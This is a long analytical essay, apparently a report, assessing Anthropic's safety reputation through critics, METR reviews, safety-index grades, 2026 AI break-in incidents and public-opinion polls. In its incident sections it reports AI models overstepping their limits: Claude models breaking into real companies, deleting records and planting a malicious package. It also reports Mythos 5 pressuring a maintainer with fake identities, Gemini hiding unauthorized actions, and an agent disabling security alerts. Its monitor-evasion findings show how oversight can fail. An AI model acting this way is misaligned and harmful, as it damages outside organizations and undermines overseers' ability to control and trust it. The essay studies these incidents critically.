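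Anthropic has been accused of making a "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good." Its voting structure does concentrate power in seven people, but it also keeps Google and Amazon from using votes to push for faster growth. The Center for AI Safety is more concerned about charity. It argues that Anthropic's leaders built most of the field of AI safety and are "roughly its sole funder," which discourages researchers from criticizing the company, and that the founders' donations will deepen this dependence. The prospect of such large donations could well make people cautious, but the number of safety organizations whose leaders signed suggests that "sole funder" is an exaggeration.

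The conservative site Hot Air similarly charges that the outside auditors Amodei wants would be his own associates. Under his proposal, though, government agencies would test the models themselves or license the testers, and could refuse a license to anyone too close to Anthropic.

### The protest and the replies

On the day of the listing, more than 100 people gathered outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, and Coxon spoke to them. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who had called that summer's pauses a good first step, told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community," and that many researchers he knew considered it the company most likely to get everyone killed. Former employees also told Nolan that the company had at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it grew to more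 than 5,000 people. Anthropic replied that it remained true to its vision of getting AI companies to compete on safety.

Amodei had given a fuller answer in October, in his reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, prints in full. Calvin had asked what kind of company Anthropic was, and listed nine things that troubled him, including huge computing deals and heavy spending on speeding up AI research. Amodei answered with a list of decisions that had been "very costly to us commercially." Besides the dispute with the Pentagon, it included these:

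- Anthropic had models of the Mythos class in February and did not sell them generally until June. Amodei thinks this probably cost it a significant part of a lead of several months.
- Its filters against bioweapons block so many legitimate questions that competitors advertise their own looser ones.
- It refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control, including those that operate through other countries.
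- It supports limits on exporting chips to China, against the wishes of business partners it depends on.

The delay of Mythos is the best evidence on the list of concern for safety, because a company that cared only about profit would have had a strong reason to sell the model earlier. The filters were also costly for Anthropic, although it had just sharply reduced the interruptions they cause in its newest models. The decisions on China are weaker evidence, since restricting chips also holds back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

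Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled three of Calvin's examples better: the draft bill, its remark that "you can't do safety from second place," and a letter telling Congress that Claude's break-ins during security tests were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, a claim the company later withdrew.

That remark sums up what divides Anthropic from its critics in the safety community. Mowshowitz, who is not among the signatories listed on the statement's website, thinks Anthropic may be the best of the available companies and still "insufficient to meet the moment." He does not believe its costly decisions were secret schemes, but he objects that the company is racing toward both superintelligence and better safety practices, and pushing its rivals to do the same. If Amodei is right that careful engineering can make advanced AI safe, having a careful company in the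 lead reduces the risk, but if nobody yet knows how to make it safe, that company mainly brings the danger closer.

Hubinger shows that someone can hold the gloomier view of the science and still think it is better to work inside the company. Others who stayed silent may agree with him or, as the Center for AI Safety suggests, may fear losing funding, so their silence isn't evidence for either side.

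### What the share price can and cannot show

Anthropic raised about $81.3 billion in the largest initial share offering ever, and its value rose roughly 17 percent on the first day of trading, to about $1.75 trillion. By November 28, Nolan reported, its value had fallen around 40 percent from that first close, to closer to $1 trillion.

The rise and fall of Anthropic's share price are not good evidence of whether investors ignored the protesters or listened to them. The MisAnthropic Statement and Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause were public before trading began, so they can't explain why the price rose one week and fell the next. The company sold only about 5 percent of its shares, so a small group of buyers and sellers set the value of the whole. It also listed during a sell-off of AI stocks, after a quarter in which its growth had slowed sharply.

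Even if investors feared extinction, that would not lower Anthropic's share price. Suppose an investor expects Anthropic's shares to gain 10 percent in a year and government bonds to gain 4 percent, and also believes there is a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone first. The shares and the bonds would be equally worthless if that happened, and the shares would do better if it did not, so the investor buys the shares, just as someone who saw no danger would. Mowshowitz made the same point about Anthropic's stock and bonds.

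A smaller disaster, such as an accident that led to ruinous lawsuits but left the economy intact, should affect the share price. A reputation for safety may raise the price by bringing in customers and reducing the chance of such an accident, but it may also lower the price by leading the company to delay profitable models. Buyers could push the price up either because they value Anthropic's caution or because they expect it to disappear.

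Economists would normally try to separate these influences by taking a day with important safety news, such as November 30, when Amodei announced the delay to the next model, and subtracting the change in similar companies' share prices from the change in Anthropic's. There are no good companies to compare it with yet, because Anthropic was the first company devoted solely to AI to list its shares, and its closest rivals are either private or small parts of much larger businesses.

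## What outside evaluators found

Several outside groups have tried to find out whether Anthropic is safer than its rivals. Most grade what companies publish, because that is all they can see. The testing group METR has also seen some of Anthropic's internal records.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collects evidence on each company and gives it to outside experts for grading. The seven graders of the July 2026 edition included Stuart Russell of Berkeley, co-author of the standard textbook on AI; Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance program at Oxford; and Yi Zeng of Renmin University of China.

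The experts considered 37 indicators in six domains. Most of the evidence came from the companies' own documents, and the rest from news reports, safety benchmarks and a 35-question survey that the institute sent to each company. Each expert graded only the domains they knew and decided which indicators mattered most. The institute averaged the grades within each domain and then across the six.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
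|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
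| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Anthropic came first overall, which gives some support to its claim to be the most careful developer. But converting the letter grades back into points shows that about three-fifths of its lead over OpenAI comes from information sharing and governance, which covers matters such as company structure and whistleblower protection. Both companies got a D+ in existential safety, the domain closest to Anthropic's warnings about catastrophe.

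The panel also harshly criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, finding that all four had weakened or dropped pledges to pause. It urged Anthropic to reverse the change it made in February. Anthropic still got the best grade for its safety framework, about three months after removing the promise to pause from it.

### What the grades measure

The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify what companies report. Its graders, like the researchers who scored the White House commitments, often can't tell whether a company neglects a practice or just doesn't disclose it. The institute also left out how well companies protect their models' weights from theft, because they rarely disclose this.

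Companies get credit on one indicator for answering the institute's own survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it and took the first five places, while the other four companies ranked below them. This doesn't prove that answering determined the order, because careful companies may be more willing to fill in a safety survey. Another indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe, which tests opinion as much as conduct.

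The grades also don't cover anything after June 3, 2026, seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Every frontier developer in the top four has since admitted that its models entered outside systems.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures only how much AI developers disclose. Its first edition, in October 2023, scored ten developers on 100 indicators, such as whether they revealed the sources of their training data. Meta came first with 54 points for Llama 2, while OpenAI got 48 for GPT-4 and Anthropic 36 for Claude 2. These scores are old, but they show how much a ranking depends on what it measures. Publishing Llama 2's weights earned Meta points for openness, but it also meant that Meta could never withdraw the model if someone found a dangerous use for it.

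The current harms domain of the Safety Index, which uses scores from safety benchmarks, comes closest to measuring how models behave. Anthropic has cautioned against reading too much into such scores. When it calls a model safer than the last one, it means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built," according to Ryan in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. A model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a test that counts refusals, but it would not help the people who most need it.

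Direct comparisons of behavior exist, but they are narrow. Exame's *IAs ameaçaram humanos e sabotaram tarefas em testes; entenda os casos* (2026) reports that in one set of simulations from the summer of 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro took unauthorized actions in 19 of 20 runs of a research task and hid 11 of them. The researchers warned against using the results to rank companies, because they chose the scenarios to find failures and ran each model only 20 times.

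### What METR concluded about Anthropic

METR has examined the question more directly than any grader. In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* arguing that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was low. Anthropic reasoned that its models were unlikely to be good enough at doing harm covertly, that it was very unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and that safeguards would probably stop much of whatever harm the models attempted.

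On October 20, in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have revealed a higher risk.

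Evidence that a model isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe is weak support for Anthropic's claim to be safer than its rivals, because the same reasoning would clear any competitor whose models were no stronger. This kind of safety is also temporary, since each new model is more capable and Anthropic is trying to make that happen faster.

For this review, METR saw only Anthropic's internal version of the report, and it described its work as "relatively lightweight." Anthropic could veto publication or remove any passage but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues write that the minor changes they made after Anthropic's comments did not affect their conclusions. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

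METR had much more access for a second study, which looked at how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It examined internal data and interviewed employees over about 11 weeks. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI was much of the reason. By METR's estimate, Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in one year as in the previous two.

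That is uncomfortably close to the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is AI compressing two years of progress into one. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the work.

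The better access came with heavier censorship. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. This is a respectable reason, since a detailed account of how to speed up AI research would be useful to a reckless company. But the removal means the public must now take METR's word instead of Anthropic's.

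The credibility of METR's findings depends on its independence. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It also advised Anthropic on the first Responsible Scaling Policy. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. He quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a building that also hosts some of them. He argues that an accountant with such ties to a client could not legally audit that client. He adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

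METR's findings are the best answer to the first complaint, because a captured reviewer would hardly have written "far from adequate." Its criticism has also had some effect. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and METR expected the company to revise the public version. The complaints about staff and authority are harder to answer. Anthropic has since given METR employee-level access for a team of six. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," security consultant Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

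A larger evaluator may have a conflict of interest. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that nobody should do this job while having other significant business with the developer. METR meets that standard much better than Accenture, but it is far smaller.

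### The break-ins of 2026

The year's accidents also tested companies' safety claims. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic began to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 security test runs and found three cases in which Claude had entered the systems of real organizations. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, Anthropic noticed some that its search had missed and found a fourth case. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

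In all four cases, the exercise required Claude to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but it did, because someone had set up the test wrongly.

- In January an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it tried and failed to abort its task.
- Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
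- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realized that the company was real.
- Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it within about an hour, and Claude used passwords from one of them to get into a security company's database.

The two organizations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

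Anthropic first said that these incidents were closer to operational failures than to failures of alignment, because Claude had believed that everything it met was part of the simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the middle of the attack with stronger hints that the targets were real. The model admitted more often that it might do harm, but still attacked. Only unambiguous evidence stopped it. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue. In July, the research model's decision to stop had given the company "cautious optimism", but it now looked partly like luck, since the model kept attacking in most reruns.

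Anthropic also tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the attacks. Those that block actions as they happen would have caught them. But a monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterward would have missed Mythos 5's attack, because the reasoning led it, too, to treat the environment as simulated.

In August the British government's AI Security Institute reported a fifth incident, which a misconfigured test can't explain because the institute had given Mythos 5 internet access on purpose, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model submitted malicious code to a real software project on GitHub and invented fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it, but the attack failed. When Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of runs, against 0 to 13 percent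 for three other models, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. This evidence suggests that the company known for caution had built an unusually reckless model. In a simulated version of the PyPI case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, and two newer Claude models did so about 30 percent of the time.

Fortune counted 19 cases of OpenAI's agents misbehaving that the company had published by October 16, most of them from May or June. They include the Hugging Face attack and an agent that switched off security alerts because a user had asked it not to send Slack messages. OpenAI's agents also made more than 15,000 edits to a German programming wiki, but the company said nothing about them until outside researchers documented the edits and Reuters reported the story. OpenAI then said it had not disclosed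 the episode because it was "similar to the ones we'd shared," according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Fortune (2026) later found traces of the agents on more sites, including a public statistics page at Vanderbilt University where they had left one user's access key.

Meta confirmed in August that one of its models had hacked another company during testing. In September, it emerged that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies.

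OpenAI's 19 and Anthropic's four can't be compared directly because the companies counted different things. Anthropic's four are all intrusions into other organizations' systems, while OpenAI's 19 cover many kinds of misbehavior, some of them inside the company. Anthropic's count also excludes the lesser improper actions on real websites that it described in a separate report in October, among them the false murder tip that one of its models sent to the police.

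The methods differed too. Anthropic pointed out in July that OpenAI's models had escaped by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw, whereas Claude had used access that had been left open. That is fair evidence of how hard OpenAI's agents were trying to get out. It is weaker evidence of what Claude would have done if it had been blocked, and the later findings about Mythos 5 are not encouraging.

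### Why the more open company can look worse

Even if companies defined incidents the same way, their totals would not be comparable, because the public sees only the incidents that a company both notices and reports.

| | Careful company | Careless company |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happen | 10 | 40 |
| Share the company notices | 90% | 20% |
| Incidents it knows about | 9 | 8 |
| Share it publishes | All | Half |
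| Incidents the public sees | 9 | 4 |

The careless company has four times as many incidents as its rival but appears to have fewer than half as many. Its managers might be sincere, since they know of only eight. If the company installed monitoring as good as its rival's and published everything it found, its public total would rise from 4 to 36. It would look much worse because it had become more responsible, although its models had not changed.

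Something similar may explain OpenAI's figure of 19. Its monitoring had gaps until August, and it has since adopted a framework for publishing cases. OpenAI says in *How we measure alignment* that its monitors may still miss misbehavior, and that differences in users and tasks complicate comparisons even between its own models. Anthropic's search was far larger than any other developer has described, but its first pass missed a case, and it began only after OpenAI's admission. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which relies mostly on public reports, warns that companies may have had much worse incidents that they did not report or catch.

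Anthropic's August report also contained embarrassing details that no law required it to publish. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company for disclosing them but finds them alarming. In one case, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources had run without monitoring. In another, Anthropic had trained a production model directly on misaligned behavior. Other developers have not reported such mistakes, but they may have made them too.

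Publishing therefore makes a company look better on the Safety Index and worse in a count of incidents, so the two measures err in opposite directions. Headlines and lawsuits tend to follow the count. California sued OpenAI after a run of disclosures, and a company's lawyers could reasonably conclude that it is better not to disclose another incident like the wiki.

Tyler Johnston, who runs the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events and that legislators should expand them. Compulsory reporting would stop the careless company in the example from publishing only half of what it knows, but it would not help with the 32 incidents the company never noticed, and it might give managers a reason not to look. An outsider with access to the logs could estimate how many incidents a company misses by planting known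 cases and counting how many its monitors catch. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's break-ins lets it, initially for eight weeks, read transcripts from outside the period when they happened and talk to employees about confidential matters. METR could use that access to run such a test, but comparing companies would require the same access at OpenAI, Google and Meta.

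## What surveys show the public believes

METR and the Safety Index graders write mainly for specialists. A reputation for safety can influence ordinary customers only if they have heard of the company and think it differs from its rivals.

### Who has heard of Anthropic

Between March 13 and 20, 2026, about two weeks after the government blacklisted Anthropic, Caltech researchers asked 2,187 registered voters from the polling firm YouGov's online panel which companies on a list they had heard of. *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026) reports that 96 percent had heard of Google, 74 percent of OpenAI, 47 percent of Anthropic and 15 percent of xAI. Only 1.8 percent claimed to have heard of Moros, an invented company on the list, so careless answers probably did little to inflate the other figures.

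Recognition of Anthropic differed by 26 percentage points between people with postgraduate degrees and people with no more than a high school education, 20 points between Democrats and Republicans, and about 12 points between men and women. Alvarez and colleagues asked only about recognition, so a voter who had seen the name in one headline counted the same as someone who used Claude every day. Registered voters tend to follow the news more closely than other adults, so the share of all Americans who recognized Anthropic was probably lower.

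Few people knew Anthropic from using Claude. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults from February 17 to 23 for the Pew Research Center report *Americans and AI 2026*, and found that 44 percent used ChatGPT, 24 percent Gemini, 8 percent Grok and 6 percent Claude. If this sample is roughly comparable to the one asked about awareness of Anthropic, only about one in eight people who had heard of the company used Claude, and the rest knew it from news and advertising. Awareness of a company can also lag behind awareness of its product. The share of people who used Grok was more than half the share who had heard of its maker, xAI.

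### Fifteenth in reputation

The market research firm The Harris Poll and the news site Axios publish an annual ranking of corporate reputations, the Axios Harris Poll 100. In May 2026 it placed Anthropic 15th and OpenAI 68th, Axios reported. It was Anthropic's first year on the list, according to The Washington Times (2026).

Axios (2026) describes how a company gets a place:

1. From December 15 to 22, 2025, Harris asked 6,226 people to name the two companies with the best reputations and the two with the worst. The 100 companies with the most mentions, good or bad, made the list.
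2. From February 13 to March 3, 2026, Harris asked a second sample of 18,523 people which of the 100 companies they were familiar with, and had them rate a few of those. About 325 people rated each company.

Anthropic therefore qualified for the list before its Super Bowl commercials and its public break with the Pentagon, though some respondents may have named it for having the worst reputation.

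*Which companies have the best and worst reputations, according to Americans?* (Giles, 2026) reports "very good" scores for Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google's parent company, and less favorable ones for Meta and X. *What the Data Say* (Day), a newsletter from the marketing group that owns Harris, gives the changes since 2025. The 2024 scores below come from Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024).

| Company | Voters who had heard of it, March 2026 | Harris score or rank, 2024 | Harris result, 2026 |
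|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 96% | In the 70s | "Very good" |
| Microsoft | At least 92% | In the 70s | "Very good," down 2.8 points in a year |
| Meta | At least 92% | 59.6 | Relatively unfavorable, up 4.1 points in a year |
| OpenAI | 74% | 71.8 (68th) | 68th |
| Nvidia | 54% | 81.2 (1st) | 4th |
| Anthropic | 47% | Not on the list | 15th |

People who knew both AI companies clearly saw them as different. But Harris lets people rate only companies they know, and fewer than half of voters had heard of Anthropic. Harris weights its raters to match the adult population, which corrects for having too many graduates or Democrats among them. Weighting can't correct for any difference in opinion between Republicans who follow AI closely enough to rate Anthropic and Republicans who don't.

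The score also measures much more than ethics, combining trust and character with matters such as a company's products and business prospects. In 2026 Harris dropped two attributes, "values" and "good causes," which were probably the closest to what Anthropic advertises. The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) lists Anthropic beside Toyota, Honda and Samsung as a company with which people have "durable, reliable relationships." That is closer to what business buyers mean by safety than to preventing a catastrophe.

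Republicans and Democrats rated Anthropic within 1 point of each other in 2026. Republicans rated OpenAI 12 points higher than Democrats did that year, up from 1 point higher in 2024. John Gerzema, who runs Harris, said that AI companies had all shifted to the right "with the exception of Anthropic," but Anthropic had no earlier score for comparison. The company's defiance of the Pentagon, which Axios mentions in the same passage, is unlikely to be the main reason for its ranking, because 14 of the 19 days of interviews came before Trump ordered agencies to stop using Claude.

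The dispute probably did more harm to OpenAI's image than good to Anthropic's. Digiday's *In graphic detail* reports the analytics firm Pulsar's scores for the tone of public conversation about both companies from February 20 to March 4. After OpenAI signed its contract, Anthropic's score rose from 61.2 to 63.9 out of 100, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3. OpenAI's fall accounts for about 70 percent of the increase in the gap between them. The scores cover only people who were talking about the companies, and most of the public was not.

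### Voters who trust none of them

Anthropic does much worse in polling of voters in general. The polling firm co/efficient surveyed 1,566 registered voters by text message and landline from May 2 to 4, 2026, for the consultancy Veleonis. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports that Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft had net favorable ratings, averaging 20 points. Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Musk's X and xAI all had net unfavorable ratings of 20 to 42 points. Among chief executives, Dario Amodei had a net rating of -33, Sam Altman -51 and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg -66. Satya Nadella of Microsoft did best, at -3.

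Veleonis also asked which of the eight companies voters trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Fifty-nine percent chose none or were unsure, and Google led the companies with 10 percent. Anthropic, which has built its public identity on responsible development, therefore got no more than 10 percent. By comparison, 34 percent named Apple as the company they trusted most on phone privacy. Apple had far more customers to reach and had spent a decade building on its refusal to help the FBI.

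Veleonis sells advice about public opinion, so a finding that AI companies have a serious trust problem suits its business. But an August poll by the broadcaster CNBC is consistent with that finding. More than two-thirds of Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Amodei to expand the use of AI responsibly, and the results for Altman, Zuckerberg and four other executives were similar, according to Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026).

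The Harris and Veleonis results can both be right, because people who know Anthropic may admire it while those who have barely heard of it may treat it as one more AI company. In both surveys, Anthropic or its chief executive came out ahead of the OpenAI counterpart, so the public does seem to see some difference between the two companies, though most voters distrust both.

### Trust in the industry

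Anthropic paid YouGov to survey 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025. Anthropic (2026) reported that 15 percent trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. The federal government was trusted by 20 percent and independent experts were trusted by 43 percent. Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate distrust of its own industry, but it had an interest in the finding that 71 percent wanted the government involved in regulating AI. It published the results alongside its own policy proposals.

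The survey's large size reduces only chance error, which is all that its stated margin of 0.6 points covers. It doesn't remove any bias that arises because people sign up for YouGov's panel themselves. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, leaves out such panels because they can mislead badly. He cites one in which 20 percent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, the figure was 3 percent.

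The surveys that recruit people at random also find little trust, although they measure trust in different things. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) covers businesses in general, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers what AI systems produce.

| Survey | Dates and sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (paid for by the company) | Nov. 1 to Dec. 11, 2025; 51,993 people on an opt-in panel | AI companies making decisions about AI | 15% trust them |
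| Gottfried and colleagues, for Pew | Feb. 17 to 23, 2026; 5,119 adults, recruited at random | US companies developing and using AI responsibly | About 60% not confident |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | March 19 to 23, 2026; 1,397 adults, by phone | Information that AI generates | 21% trust it most or almost all of the time |
| Gallup, with Bentley University | May 4 to 11, 2026; 3,270 adults, recruited at random | Businesses using AI responsibly | 27% trust them "a lot" or "some" |

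These percentages measure different attitudes. Someone might expect AI companies to behave responsibly and still not want them to decide how society uses the technology, which would help explain why Anthropic's figure is the lowest. None of the four questions asked people to compare developers, so the results don't show whether people trust careful companies more than careless ones.

According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*, 64 percent of respondents to Anthropic's survey feared job losses and 27 percent feared a rogue AI destroying civilization. The rogue AI scenario is Anthropic's most distinctive warning, but it was the least common of the 20 worries listed. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Roser reports that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat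 concerned. The break-ins that summer may have alarmed people, but the wording probably explains much of the difference, because it is easier to agree that one named danger is worrying than to pick it from a long list. In the same poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies, according to Quinnipiac University Poll.

In Quinnipiac's March poll, the military use of AI that Anthropic had accepted was less popular than the one it had refused. Respondents opposed the military using AI to select targets by 51 to 36 percent, and split almost evenly, 45 to 44, on using it in surveillance for security purposes. Anthropic had allowed Claude to help choose targets for people to approve but refused mass surveillance of Americans. The comparison is rough because the poll's questions did not mention human approval or specify whom the military would be watching, and either detail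 might have changed the answers.

### Do warnings damage trust?

AI companies' own warnings may be partly to blame if people fear AI and distrust the companies that make it. *Anthropic CEO Rejects “Pessimistic Remarks Trigger AI Backlash”* (Zhitong Finance, 2026) reports that an investor argued in August 2026 that Amodei's talk of danger had fed the backlash against AI, particularly against data centers.

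Amodei replied in a long post on X, calling the problem "fundamentally a crisis of trust" (quoted in Willison, 2026). He wrote that ordinary people distrust companies, governments and the technology industry for reasons that go back decades, and that most would find an advertisement promising that AI will cure cancer deceptive. "The thing that will work is actually curing cancer," he added. He also claimed that honesty about risks damages public trust no more than avoiding the subject, and may damage it less, according to *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust* (Ma, 2026).

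About ten days later, Gioino (2026) made the opposite case in *What Anthropic’s Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry’s painful lesson*, arguing that Anthropic's emphasis on safety implies that all AI is unsafe. She thinks it impresses engineers, corporate buyers and investors but frightens everyone else. Her example is an Anthropic commercial that showed a burning house and rows of tombstones while a voice asked whether people can trust AI. She compares Anthropic with the airlines, which by the 1930s avoided advertisements showing mountains, night flights, open water or maintenance work because these might make people think of a crash. Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s by reassuring passengers about security during a wave of threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed one of its planes over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The aviation security expert Glen Winn says this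 persuaded the industry to permanently stop using the word "safe".

The comparison is imperfect because Pan Am told its passengers they were secure and then suffered a disaster, whereas Amodei tells people that AI is dangerous. An AI disaster would make his warnings look accurate, but if Anthropic's own model were responsible, people might stop believing its claim to be the careful company. Airlines could also stop talking about safety because government inspectors checked their planes, and AI companies have no equivalent.

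The surveys don't fully support either side. Gallup found that the share of Americans who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Decades of distrust can explain why trust is low, but not why opinion improved and then worsened so quickly. Warnings about catastrophe don't explain the shift well either, since Anthropic was already making them while opinion improved. Most of the recent change also came before the alarm over Mythos in April 2026. In March, Quinnipiac had already found that 55 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up from 44 percent a year earlier.

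Fear about jobs fits the timing better. In the same Quinnipiac polls, the share expecting AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56 to 70 percent. Amodei had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, though he has since softened that prediction. Axios blames such predictions by executives for part of the public's apprehension. If Amodei's warnings have hurt the industry, the ones about jobs are the more likely cause. But people may also have been reacting to layoffs, or to their own experience of what AI can do.

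An experiment could separate these causes by giving two randomly assigned groups the same short descriptions of Anthropic and OpenAI, and telling only one group that Anthropic takes special care because AI could cause a catastrophe. Everyone would then rate both companies and choose a chatbot. In an invented example, the warning might raise the share who trust Anthropic from 30 to 35 percent and cut the share who trust OpenAI from 30 to 22 percent. Anthropic would have gained from its warning while average trust in the two companies fell, so its marketing staff and Gioino would both be right.

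Neither Gioino nor Amodei cites an experiment of this kind, and the surveys above did not vary what people read about a company. Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to detect a five-point change reliably. That is a small fraction of the 51,993 people questioned about AI in general in polling that Anthropic paid for.
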